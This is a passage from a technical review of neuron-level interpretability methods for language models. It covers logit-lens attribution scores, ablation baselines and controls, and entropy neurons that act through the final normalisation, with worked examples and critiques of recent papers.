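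Across the prompts tested, feed-forward neurons in early and middle layers usually activated attention neurons in middle and late layers, which then activated feed-forward value neurons near the end of the network.

The query score can also miss important neurons because it holds the attention weights fixed, and an early neuron may matter mostly by changing where a head attends. Yu's study of "The capital of France is" suggests that this happens. To find out why a late attention layer raised "Paris" over "London", Yu subtracted each earlier layer's output at "France" and recomputed the late layer's output. Nearly every earlier layer mattered when the attention weights could change, but when they were held fixed, the initial vector for "France" mattered far more than anything else. The query score would therefore miss most of the effect of the layers in between.

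Another problem is that inner products grow with the length of the vector written. In GPT2-large, the first feed-forward layer had the highest query score for all six kinds of fact that Yu and Ananiadou studied, from languages to months. This looks more like a general property of that layer than knowledge of any particular fact. In Llama-7B, the highest-scoring layers varied by kind of fact and were mostly in the middle of the model. Llama-7B's feed-forward neurons are also gated, so their activation is a product of two inner products, and a share of one inner product is not a share of the activation. Yu and Ananiadou avoid this problem in their main test by looking for the neurons that activate attention neurons, which have no gate.

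### Removing the highest-scoring neurons

To test the scores, Yu and Ananiadou took question-and-answer pairs from TriviaQA whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They kept only prompts for which the model ranked the correct token in its top ten and above every other word of the same kind, which left 1,350 prompts for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. For each prompt, they set the 200 highest-scoring attention neurons and the 100 highest-scoring feed-forward neurons to zero and reran the model.

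In Llama-7B, removing the 300 top-scoring neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 99.6%, while removing randomly chosen neurons lowered it by 0.14%. In GPT2-large, removing the top-scoring neurons lowered it by 99.2%. (An appendix gives 97.1% for Llama-7B, but the breakdown by type of fact beside it agrees with 99.6%.) The 300 neurons are only about 0.06% of the attention and feed-forward neurons in Llama-7B, so the score does find neurons that matter. It also did better than seven other quick scores in a separate test that removed ten neurons at a time.

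However, almost any sensible score would outperform a random choice of neurons, because most neurons do very little on a given prompt. Yu and Ananiadou also chose the neurons separately for each prompt, using that prompt's answer. The result therefore supports the ranking on a single prompt, but it doesn't show that the same neurons contribute to the same fact when it is worded differently.

Removing the top 1,000 query neurons in the shallower feed-forward layers reduced the probability of the correct answer by 95% in both models. This supports the idea that neurons with little direct connection to the answer can still be necessary for it. However, early neurons affect all later layers, so some of the drop may come from general damage to the model.

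The same data allow a rough check of whether the scores add up. In GPT2-large, the scores of the top 200 attention neurons sum to about 4.4 nats on average over the six kinds of fact, and those of the top 100 feed-forward neurons sum to another 4.4. If the scores added up and predicted the effect of removal, removing these neurons would reduce the answer's probability by a factor of about 6,000. The measured fall was 99.2%, a factor of 125. The true gap is probably smaller, because average probabilities depend mostly on the prompts where the answer remained most probable after removal. Even so, the scores seem better suited to ranking neurons than to predicting how much removing them changes the answer's probability.

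### Large scores that cancel out

Many neurons outside the top few hundred also have positive scores, and many others have negative ones. For language facts in Llama-7B, the positive feed-forward scores sum to 77.4 nats, but the sum over all feed-forward neurons is only 2.5. The negative scores must therefore come to about −75. GPT2-large has the same pattern for every kind of fact. The negative sums below are the differences between the other two totals:

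| Feed-forward scores in GPT2-large (nats) | Language | Capital | Country | Colour | Number | Month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scores | 70.1 | 69.4 | 69.1 | 72.0 | 62.3 | 66.6 |
| Negative scores | −70.1 | −67.5 | −67.7 | −69.5 | −58.3 | −64.7 |
| All neurons | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Top 100 neurons | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.7 |

Yu and Ananiadou point out that the scores of the top 100 neurons have a sum similar to that of all neurons together. But the top 100 contribute only 6 or 7% of the positive total. The two sums are close only because the positive and negative scores of the remaining 184,000 or so neurons nearly cancel. For languages, those remaining scores sum to −4.2.

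The cancellation may also explain how so few neurons can have such a large effect. If support and opposition almost balance, removing a little support is enough to change the result. Yu had already found that support was spread out in the 16-layer model, where the ten highest-scoring neurons in a layer never supplied more than about 35% of that layer's positive total.

Attention neurons' scores cancel less than feed-forward neurons' scores. In GPT2-large, the attention neurons' positive scores sum to 28.8 nats for languages, and all their scores sum to 7.3. By this measure, attention contributes more to the answer on balance than the feed-forward layers, although its positive scores have a much smaller total. But errors in additivity also affect these sums. The feed-forward layers' positive and negative scores each total about 70 nats in magnitude, so an error of a few percent would be as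 large as their net score, and I wouldn't conclude much from whether that net score is 0.0 or 2.5.

### Decoding a vector from the middle of the model

Yu and Ananiadou motivate their score by splitting the final residual vector into v and everything else, and asking how much v changes the prediction. But they compute the score by adding v to an intermediate vector, which can give quite different results.

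Take the neuron that scored 0.69 nats when its layer's input decoded to logits of 1, 2 and 1. If the final logits are 4, 2 and 1, as in the earlier three-token example, subtracting the neuron's contribution lowers the log-probability of "Paris" by only 0.24 nats. The neuron's contribution is the same, but later layers have made "Paris" much more likely, so it adds less to the log-probability. An intermediate vector may also give most of its probability to tokens that later layers would make unlikely anyway, and suppressing those tokens still raises a neuron's score.

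The intermediate probabilities may not mean much. Training only requires the unembedding to work on the final vector. Earlier layers can store information in directions that later layers will transform, and decoding an earlier layer's vector directly (a technique known as the logit lens) then gives a distorted or meaningless prediction. For example, most of Yu and Ananiadou's own query neurons make sense in terms of tokens only after an attention head has transformed their output. Their conclusion that all the neurons contributing directly to an answer lie in deep layers may therefore be partly a result of decoding working better in those layers.

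One remedy is the tuned lens, which trains a linear map and an offset for each layer so that the decoded vector matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This usually makes intermediate predictions more sensible. But the map would also transform what the neuron writes, so the score would combine the neuron's direct contribution with the typical effect of later layers on similar vectors. Because the map is fitted to correlations across many texts, it may be wrong about a particular neuron on a particular prompt.

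The score also depends on how the final normalisation is handled. GPT2-large and Llama-7B both normalise the last residual vector before the unembedding, but Yu and Ananiadou's formula multiplies the intermediate vector by the unembedding directly. Leaving out the normalisation changes the size of every logit, and hence how sharply the softmax separates the tokens. Including it requires choosing a scale. If the intermediate vector has a scale of 1 and the final vector a scale of 4, a raw contribution of 2 becomes 2 logits when divided by the intermediate scale and 0.5 when divided by the final one. Anyone reporting these scores should say which version they computed.

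A simple check avoids most of these difficulties. Instead of adding v to the intermediate vector, one can subtract it from the final vector, keep the normalisation scale from the clean run, and take

log p(w | final vector) − log p(w | final vector − v).

This score is the neuron's direct effect on log-probability, with the sign reversed. It still needs only one forward pass, and it doesn't require decoding an intermediate vector. The layer totals no longer add up exactly, and all neurons get small scores on prompts where the model's prediction is very confident. But if a neuron ranks highly by both calculations, its rank is unlikely to be a side effect of decoding too early.

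### How later papers use the score

In *ACE*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) use the score to decide where to edit facts in GPT-J and Qwen3-8B. They study questions that need more than one fact, such as which country an athlete's sport comes from. Editing the athlete's sport should change the country too, but with earlier methods it often doesn't. They treat the unstated sport as a source of query neurons, which activate value neurons for the country, and edit both query and value layers. Leaving out the query layers lowered performance by 16.5%, and leaving out the value layers lowered it by 40.5%, so both scores seem to find useful places to edit.

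They keep Yu and Ananiadou's formula but call the shift in probability the neuron's "causal influence", although computing it changes nothing inside the model. Their causal evidence comes from a separate experiment, in which setting the top 1% of neurons for a kind of fact to zero lowered accuracy on those facts by more than 90%, compared with 8 to 9% for a random 1%. They also rank whole layers by summing the scores of their neurons. Because the scores cancel so much, a small error in additivity could reorder the layers. Scoring each layer's whole output would avoid this problem.

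Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) make a larger change in *NEAT*. They correctly describe Yu and Ananiadou's score as the gain from adding a neuron's write when discussing earlier work. But in their list of baselines, they define it as the log-probability of the model's top prediction on the clean run minus that prediction's log-probability after ablating the neuron. If they computed it that way, the baseline measures a total effect, and its results are weak evidence about the original score.

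Their own method looks for neurons that represent a concept, such as hate speech, across many texts. They average the last-layer vectors of 2,000 hateful comments and feed the result into GPT2-large as if it were a token vector. In each layer, they remove one neuron at a time from the layer's output, decode what remains through the final LayerNorm and the unembedding, and add up the absolute changes in log-probability over a list of hateful words. Unlike Yu and Ananiadou's score, this one uses a comparison vector that includes all the other neurons in the layer, applies normalisation when decoding, and takes absolute values, so neurons that suppress hateful words can score as high as those that promote them.

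Kavuri and colleagues removed the ten highest-ranked neurons and tested the model on ten hateful sentences. The probability of the correct last word fell to about 5 in a million on average, which they take as evidence that the neurons represent hate speech. But a uniform guess over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give about 20 in a million. Since the model did worse than a uniform guess on every test sentence, it probably lost much more than one concept. The obvious control is to remove the same neurons and measure the loss on ordinary text.

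## Removing a neuron and rerunning the model

To measure a neuron's total effect, an experimenter ablates the neuron, which means replacing its activation and rerunning the rest of the model.

### The procedure

For a single neuron, the steps are:

1. Choose the prompts, and the token positions at which to replace the activation.
2. Choose the baseline, the value a′ that will replace the activation a.
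3. Run the unmodified model and store its next-token distribution, p.
4. Run the model again, putting a′ in place of a at the neuron's layer. This adds (a′ − a)u to the residual stream, and every later attention head, neuron and normalisation step then works from the altered stream.
5. Compare the new distribution q with p, for example by KL(p ‖ q) or by the change in the target token's log-probability.
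6. Average the result over the prompts.
7. Do the same for control neurons and compare.

The measured effect depends on the positions at which the activation is replaced, because attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones. Replacing it at every position of "The capital of France is" captures anything the neuron contributes at "France" that an attention head in a later layer moves to "is". Replacing it only at "is" captures just what the neuron does at the position where the model makes its prediction.

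The ranking also depends on the number of prompts. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, ranked the neurons of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on 378 programming tasks, using a score from forward passes alone, and repeated the ranking on smaller samples. For MLP neurons, the overlap between the top 1% from ten tasks and the top 1% from all 378 (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either) was only 0.58. It was 0.82 with 100 tasks and 0.89 with 200. Rankings by ablation may need more or fewer prompts, but ten is probably too few.

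Wang and colleagues also scored neurons only at the first token of each answer. Zeroing the neurons chosen that way lowered the model's accuracy on the tasks from 82% to 70%, whereas zeroing those chosen using all the answer's tokens lowered it to 3%. They attribute the difference to the smaller number of observations. But neurons that help write code may also have little effect on an answer's first token, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

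### Zero, mean, resampled and counterfactual baselines

| Baseline | Value put in place of the activation | What the effect measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The neuron's whole write, including any part that is the same on every prompt |
| Mean | The neuron's average over a set of texts | How far this prompt moves the write from its usual value |
| Resampled | The neuron's value on another text, chosen at random | What happens when information from another text replaces this prompt's |
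| Counterfactual | The neuron's value on a matched prompt that differs in one respect | The part of the write that depends on that difference |

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on "The capital of France is", 4.9 on "The capital of Italy is" and 3 on average over ordinary text. On the France prompt, zero ablation removes 5u from the residual stream, where u is the neuron's output weight vector. Mean ablation removes 2u, and substituting the activation from the Italy prompt removes only 0.1u. This neuron might be essential for answering with a city without helping the model choose Paris over Rome.

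For pruning, zero is the right baseline, because deleting a neuron has the same effect as setting its activation to zero (unless someone adds its average write to the layer's bias). For most other purposes zero is arbitrary. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral value for the model.

A neuron's mean activation depends on the texts used to compute it. An average over prompts about capitals preserves everything those prompts have in common, which an average over ordinary text does not. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses this dependence in some of its experiments, replacing activations on text in one language with their averages over text in another.

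Counterfactual prompts have to match token by token so each position has a counterpart. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used pairs such as "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table", which require different verbs, and discarded any pair of unequal length. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, object that constructing such pairs takes human judgement and that they may not exist for more general behaviour. The replacement value also depends on the original prompt, so it may still give the model useful information about that prompt.

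### Why an unusual value does damage of its own

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a neuron's activation can harm the prediction. The replacement removes the information the activation carried about the prompt, which they call deletion. It may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The model may then process the prompt as if it were a different one, or end up with a combination of activations that never occurred in training. An ablation is meant to measure deletion, but the output changes for both reasons.

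For small changes, the formula for KL as half the variance of the logit changes makes the separation explicit. The logit changes are proportional to a − a′, so the KL on one prompt is about ½c(a − a′)², where c is the variance, across tokens, of the logit change per unit of activation. If c is similar on every prompt, then for any constant baseline

mean KL ≈ ½c [ Var(a) + (ā − a′)² ],

where ā is the neuron's mean activation. The variance term is the cost of losing the neuron's information, and is the same whatever the constant. The other term grows with the distance between the baseline and the neuron's usual value.

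For a neuron with a mean activation of 3, a standard deviation of 0.5 and c = 0.04, mean ablation gives a KL divergence of 0.005 nats. Zero ablation gives 0.185 nats, 37 times as much, and nearly all of it arises because zero is far from the neuron's mean. Resampling gives 0.010 nats, because the squared difference between two independent draws is on average twice the variance.

The mean is the best constant if the formula's assumption about c holds. If the output is instead more sensitive to the neuron on some prompts than on others, the best constant is an average that gives those prompts more weight. The mean can also be a value that the neuron rarely or never takes. For example, a neuron whose activation is 0 on 90% of tokens and 10 on the rest has a mean of 1.

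Li and Janson therefore propose optimal ablation, which replaces the neuron's activation with the constant a* that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones. They argue that every constant conveys equally little about the prompt, so any extra damage from a constant other than a* must come from spoofing rather than lost information. Resampling at random cannot do less damage on average than a*, because its expected damage averages the damage from different constants.

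### Evidence on the choice of baseline

Li and Janson tested their method on attention heads and whole MLP layers in GPT-2 Small, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". They found each optimal value by gradient descent, starting from the mean. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. If their argument is right, most of the damage measured with the usual baselines on this task came from spoofing. The percentages also suggest that resampling did nearly twice as much damage as mean ablation. The small-change formula predicts roughly this ratio, but it doesn't explain why mean ablation did three times as much damage as optimal ablation.

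The optimal constant does the least damage by definition, so these percentages don't show that it ranks components any better. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for both mean and resampled ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation. Counterfactual ablation isn't a ground truth, but the low figure for zero ablation means that the baseline can change which components look important. These figures may not carry over to single neurons, which move the residual stream much less than a whole layer does. For a single neuron, a* is one number, so trying a handful of values would come close to it, but each value would need its own set of reruns.

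Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared baselines by replacing large random groups of attention neurons. They introduced peak ablation, which sets each neuron to its most common value. With half the attention neurons of Mistral 7B replaced, the accuracy of its top prediction fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with the peak value, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. It fell much further, to 27.0%, 26.1% and 17.9%, with values from random characters, random tokens and text written by another model. In those three cases, half the neurons carried information about the wrong text, which is spoofing on a large scale. The milder baselines did not always rank in the same order. With 90% of neurons replaced in RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks, zero did less damage than the peak value.

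Zero, mean and peak ablation gave similar results in this study because most attention neurons have values centred near zero. Pochinkov and colleagues left out MLP neurons because their activation functions favour positive values, so the choice between zero and the mean could matter more for them.

The choice between zero and mean ablation seems to matter more when a neuron's mean activation is far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most responsive to various grammatical rules in both ways and correlated the resulting drops in accuracy. The correlation was at least 0.988 in five models whose mean activations were almost exactly zero, including versions of Llama and Mistral. It was 0.54 in GPT-2, where means are often far from zero. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also found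 little difference for five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating them lowered the score on school mathematics problems by 41 points with zero and 36 with the mean.

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared zero and mean ablation on neurons in reward models, which score answers during training, and found that mean ablation consistently gave more variable results. It used zero ablation for the remaining experiments.

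Plotting the neuron's activations over ordinary text helps in choosing whether to replace its activation with zero or with its mean. If the mean is small compared with the standard deviation, the two replacements will give nearly the same result. Otherwise, the safest course is to run both and count a neuron as important only if it ranks highly in each.

### Averaging over prompts and responses

A neuron that raises the target's log-probability by 0.5 nats on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.5 nats on the other half has an average effect of zero. This could easily happen with gated neurons, whose activations change sign. KL is never negative, so its values can't cancel when averaged. With a signed measure, reporting the mean absolute effect alongside the mean solves the problem.

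A mean KL can still hide rare but large effects, and a small sample may miss them altogether. If a neuron matters at one position in 1,000, a random sample of 500 positions has about a 61% chance of including none of the important ones. With 3,000 positions, the chance is still 5%. Besides the mean, researchers can report the largest KL values and the share of positions where the KL exceeds a threshold, and then examine the texts containing those positions.

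Wang and colleagues also criticise plain averages for hiding variation between inputs. Their score is a cautious estimate of a neuron's mean contribution, which subtracts more from the mean when the contributions vary more. But the amount subtracted reflects uncertainty about the mean, so it shrinks as observations accumulate. Over the 98,560 token positions in their programming set, it is about half a percent of the standard deviation, so it barely lowers the score of a neuron with a few very large contributions.

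For a whole response, *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* gives both models the tokens that the unmodified model wrote and averages the KL per token. With x_<t for the tokens before step t, the divergence over a response of T tokens is

D = (1/T) Σ_t KL( p(· | x_<t) ‖ q(· | x_<t) ).

A single pass of the ablated model over the prompt and the finished response gives its distribution at every step, so it doesn't have to generate anything. If the unmodified model sampled the response from its own probabilities, the sum of the per-step KL divergences is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses of that length.

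Dividing by T makes long and short responses comparable, but it dilutes effects on single tokens. If removing a neuron changes the model's prediction only at the token that contains the answer, with a KL of 2 nats there, the mean over a 100-token response is 0.02 nats. The method also doesn't measure how far the ablated model would drift if it wrote its own response, so it is useful to measure the change in accuracy on a real task as well.

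### The cost of testing every neuron

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in total. Testing every neuron on one prompt takes 458,752 reruns. For a prompt of 100 tokens, that means processing 46 million tokens. At 100 reruns per second, one prompt would take 76 minutes and 1,000 such prompts 53 days. Resampling with ten draws per neuron would multiply these times by ten.

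Much of this work is avoidable. Ablating a neuron changes nothing in the layers below it, so each rerun can start from stored residual vectors at the neuron's own layer, which saves about half the computation on average. All the neurons in one layer start from the same vectors and can share a batch. If the experimenter replaces the activation only at the last position, nothing changes at earlier positions, so each rerun has to process one token instead of 100. Starting at the neuron's layer and processing one token together reduce the scan's computation by a factor of about 200, but replacing the activation only at the last position misses everything the neuron contributes through attention from earlier positions.

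Shortlisting neurons with an estimate that takes less compute, often one based on gradients, avoids most of the reruns. The forward-pass score in *RACE* took less than ten minutes to compute for all 378 programming tasks on one consumer graphics card.

### Control neurons and control texts

Removing almost anything from a trained network does some harm, so the effect of removing selected units needs to be compared with the effect of removing random ones. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* reports that mean ablation of the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.9% on average, while mean ablation of random units lowered it by 5.8%. Without this comparison, the effect specific to the selected units could have appeared nearly four times as large as it was.

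Comparing the effects of the chosen neurons and matched random neurons on the same texts makes small differences easier to detect, because some texts are harder than others for any model. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* does this with paired tests on 100 examples.

Another kind of control ablates the same neurons on a different task. In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, Han and colleagues used a gradient-based estimate to select the top 0.1% of MLP neurons for each of 46 tasks, or about 1,300 to 2,500 neurons depending on the model. They then ablated each task's neurons on every other task, with a counterfactual baseline. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks were of the same broad kind, such as grammar, and by 2.5% when they were of different kinds.

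The counterfactual baseline alone could have produced part of this contrast. A neuron that tracks singular and plural nouns probably has nearly the same activation on two versions of a sum, so swapping the two values changes little, even if the model needs the neuron for arithmetic. But Han and colleagues report similar results with zero and mean ablation, which would have shown that the model needed such a neuron.

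### Three studies that ablate groups

Recent studies mostly remove neurons in groups and measure the combined effect. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five separately trained copies of GPT-2 Small and looked for neurons whose activations correlate strongly with those of a neuron in another copy. About 5% of neurons met their threshold. Zeroing all of these "universal" neurons changed the output distribution substantially (measured by mean KL per token), while zeroing all the other neurons reportedly changed it very little.

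Taken literally, this control removes about 95% of the model's MLP neurons, nearly twenty times as many as the test itself. A minimal effect seems implausible, and the experiment needs to be repeated with random groups of the same size as the test group and with the same number of neurons from each layer. Nandan and colleagues found that universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect, so removing a control group with fewer first-layer neurons could have little effect for that reason alone.

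Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) used a control of this kind in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They study "Rosetta neurons", pairs of neurons from two models that are each other's closest match by activation correlation. They zeroed the 2,672 of Pythia-160M's 36,864 neurons that had such a match in GPT-2, and compared the result with zeroing five random sets of 2,672 other neurons, each with as many neurons from every layer as the Rosetta set. Zeroing the Rosetta neurons sharply raised perplexity on ordinary text, much more than zeroing the random sets did.

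Matching by layer rules out depth as the explanation, but Rosetta neurons might have larger writes, or mean activations further from zero, than other neurons. Random sets with similar average activations would test this. More control sets would also help, because with only five, the Rosetta neurons would do the most damage by chance one time in six. With 19, the chance would be one in 20.

Wang and colleagues used a reference corpus to look for neurons specific to a subject. Their score projects each neuron's write onto the direction of its layer's total output, and favours neurons that consistently push in that direction. After ranking the neurons of Qwen3-4B on programming tasks, they skipped any that also ranked highly on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They zeroed the top 1% of MLP neurons in each layer, about 3,500 in total. For comparison, they also zeroed the top five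 per layer, 180 in total, without using the reference corpus. The mean KL per token, in nats, was:

| MLP neurons zeroed | Programming | Mathematics | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 per layer, no reference corpus | 1.40 | 1.12 | 2.45 |
| Top 1% per layer, with reference corpus | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

Without the reference corpus, the neurons that scored highest on programming mattered even more for Wikipedia text. Measuring KL only on programming tasks would not have revealed this, and neither would some test scores. Zeroing the 180 neurons left accuracy on a broad multiple-choice knowledge test unchanged at about 82%.

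The value of 0.02 is low partly because the selection excluded neurons that scored highly on that same corpus. The mathematics result is better evidence of selectivity because the selection didn't use mathematics, and there the KL was still more than a third of its value on programming. When Wang and colleagues used a sample of web pages as the reference corpus instead, accuracy after ablation changed by at most about 3 percentage points on each of six tests, so the choice of corpus doesn't seem critical.

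They also varied the size of the group, using a separate set of programming problems on which the unmodified model scored 83.5%. Zeroing the top 0.1% of MLP neurons in each layer, about 350 in total, lowered the score by less than one point, while zeroing the top 1% lowered it to 1.2%. Zeroing ten times as many neurons had more than 80 times the effect. Dividing a group's effect by its size is therefore a poor measure of any one neuron's importance, partly because other neurons may compensate when only a few are missing.

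## Neurons whose direct and total effects differ

Projecting a neuron's output directly onto the logits gives the wrong estimate of its effect on the output distribution if the neuron acts through the final normalisation, or if later layers amplify or erase its output.

### Entropy neurons

Training usually penalises large weights, so a neuron with large weights probably does something useful. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, therefore looked at the neurons with the largest weights in GPT-2 Medium. Most were uninteresting, but one in the last layer had the 15th largest weights in the model, yet changed the logits of different tokens more evenly than any other neuron. An even change cancels in the softmax, and there was no later layer to use the neuron's output, so it seemed to do almost nothing.

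Stolfo and colleagues, who studied such neurons in several models, measure the unevenness as

LogitVar(u) = Var_t [ (e_t · u) / (‖e_t‖ ‖u‖) ],

where the double bars stand for a vector's length and the variance runs over every token t in the vocabulary. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the neuron's output vector and a token's unembedding vector. LogitVar therefore depends only on the direction of u, and a low value is remarkable only if u is also long. It also gives rare and common tokens the same weight. A neuron with a low LogitVar could still matter to the few tokens between which the model is choosing.

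A neuron can change the output distribution solely through the final normalisation. Suppose that without the neuron the residual vector has length 4 and the logits are [1, 2, 3, 4]. The neuron adds a vector of length 3, at right angles to the residual vector and to every unembedding vector. The length becomes 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². RMSNorm divides by a multiple of the length, so the logits shrink to four fifths, [0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2]. Their ranking stays the same, but the top probability falls from 0.644 to 0.574 and the entropy rises from 0.95 to 1.07 nats. The KL divergence is about 0.013 nats. If the normalisation scale is held fixed, the neuron adds nothing to any logit, so its direct effect is zero.

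Neurons that work this way are called entropy neurons. They make the model's predictions less confident. In the example, the neuron raises the loss by 0.11 nats if token 4 comes next and lowers it by 0.49 nats if the unlikely token 1 does.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the idea by fixing their neuron's activation at increasingly high values. The normalisation scale and the entropy rose much more than they did for 20 random neurons, while the rank of the correct next token hardly changed. A neuron in the previous layer, which writes in almost the opposite direction, lowered both the scale and the entropy. Adding a write v to a residual vector x changes its squared length by ‖v‖² + 2v·x, so a write that points against x can shorten it. This may also explain why the entropy sometimes fell when they raised the first neuron's activation.

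It is surprising that a long vector can have so little effect on 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues explain it with a singular value decomposition, which splits the unembedding matrix into perpendicular directions and gives the strength with which each one reaches the logits. In GPT-2 Small, the strengths drop to nearly zero at around the 755th of the 768 directions. The last dozen or so form what they call an effective null space, and the model's entropy neurons write almost exclusively into it. For any neuron, the fraction of its output vector's length that lies in this space is

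ρ = ‖V₀ᵀu‖ / ‖u‖,

where the columns of V₀ are the weakest directions. With 12 directions out of 768, a random vector would have a ρ of about 0.13.

The null space may come partly from dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some values to zero. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout, and the version with dropout had markedly lower values for about the ten weakest directions.

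### Measuring the effect of the scale

To separate the effect of the scale from the rest, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated neurons in the last layer. If x is the final residual vector on the clean run and ā the neuron's mean activation, ablation produces x′ = x + (ā − a)u. Write loss(x, s) for the loss when the model divides x by the scale s. The total effect (TE) and the direct effect (DE) are then

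TE = mean of | loss(x′, s(x′)) − loss(x, s(x)) |

DE = mean of | loss(x′, s(x)) − loss(x, s(x)) |.

The direct effect (DE) differs from the total effect (TE) only in that it keeps the scale from the clean run. The ratio 1 − DE/TE is near 1 if the neuron acts almost entirely through the scale, and near 0 if fixing the scale makes no difference. A neuron with a TE of 0.05 nats and a DE of 0.01 nats has a ratio of 0.8.

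In GPT-2 Small, the test used 25,600 tokens of C4, a collection of web text, and compared six entropy neurons with 100 random ones. The direct and total effects differed greatly only for the entropy neurons. For some of these, the direct effect was a small fraction of the total, so a ranking by direct effect would place them far too low. Neurons with a high ρ also tended to have a high ratio. The strength of the mechanism varies by model. The scale accounted for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B.

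The ratio helps find these neurons, but it isn't a true share. Suppose the change in the write alone would raise the loss by 0.02 nats on every token, and the change in scale lowers it by 0.04. The loss falls by 0.02 overall, so TE and DE are both 0.02 and the ratio is zero, although the scale had the larger effect. The ratio can also be negative when the scale partly offsets the direct effect.

Stolfo and colleagues also tested one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small on ordinary text by resetting its activation to the mean wherever it rose above the mean. The loss fell slightly where the model had been right and rose where it had been confidently wrong, which fits the hedging account. The neuron is especially active when a passage repeats, which is when the model becomes very sure of the next token. On sequences of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, resetting the neuron lowered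 the entropy on the copy by up to 70%. On short repeated phrases in natural text, the reduction was at most 20%.

If entropy neurons work through the scale, they should stop working in a model whose scale can't change. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, built such models by replacing each varying scale in GPT-2 with a constant, one at a time, and fine-tuning the model to adapt. Mean-ablating any of the top three entropy neurons raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the altered model. Fine-tuning with the normalisation left in place also weakened these neurons, though it didn't remove their effect completely, so the constant scale isn't responsible for all of the decline. The altered model was also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 nats compared with 2.86 in the original, and Baroni and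 colleagues suspect that the loss of the entropy neurons is only part of the reason.

### Scale changes from other components

Entropy neurons are an extreme case. Removing any component changes the length of the residual vector, and hence every logit. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a formula for a component with no later layers to react to it. If s is the scale before ablation and s′ the scale after it, the target's logit changes by

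Δlogit = (s/s′ − 1) × logit + (s/s′) × ΔDE,

where ΔDE is the change in the component's direct effect at the old scale. Suppose the target's logit is 10, the component contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the component shrinks the scale by 2%, so that s/s′ is 1.02. The logit rises by 0.2 because of the new scale and falls by 0.51 because of the missing contribution. It therefore falls by 0.31 overall, and a change of only 2% in the scale has hidden over a third of the direct effect.

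The scale usually shrinks because a component that promotes the right answer tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the residual vector. For one attention head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Replacing the head's output with its output on other text shrank the scale on 91% of these tokens, and replacing it with zero shrank the scale on all of them. Across several models, they estimate that the change in scale offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on such tokens, though they consider this figure only a rough indication.

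For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues calculated the change in the correct token's logit twice, once with the LayerNorm scale held fixed and once with it recomputed. The average gap between the two results was 49% of the average size of the recomputed change. Part of this gap may be a shift common to all the logits, which would not change the output distribution. A single neuron usually writes a much shorter vector than a head, so its effect on the scale should usually be smaller.

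Because of these side effects, Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the normalisation fixed during ablation, or using a baseline other than zero. Holding it fixed is sensible for a neuron suspected of promoting a particular token. But it would hide every entropy neuron, so it shouldn't be the only version anyone runs.

### Entropy neurons in newer models

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) looked for entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-1.5 and Pythia-1.4B. In Llama-3-8B, the neurons with low LogitVar and high ρ had output vectors with smaller norms than those of the other neurons. The team therefore dropped the requirement of a large norm and selected neurons by LogitVar and ρ alone.

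They then gave the models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and recorded whether the answer came from the prompt ("Italy"), from what the model had learned in training ("France") or from neither. Mean-ablating the selected neurons changed the source of the answer more often than ablating about 99% of 100 random sets of the same size did in Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, and more often than ablating 91 to 93% of them did in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B. The changes were mostly towards copying from the prompt, but they were small. In Phi-1.5, 2.5% of the answers that had come from neither source switched to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.3% for random sets. Of the answers that had come from training, 0.4% switched to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.2% for random sets.

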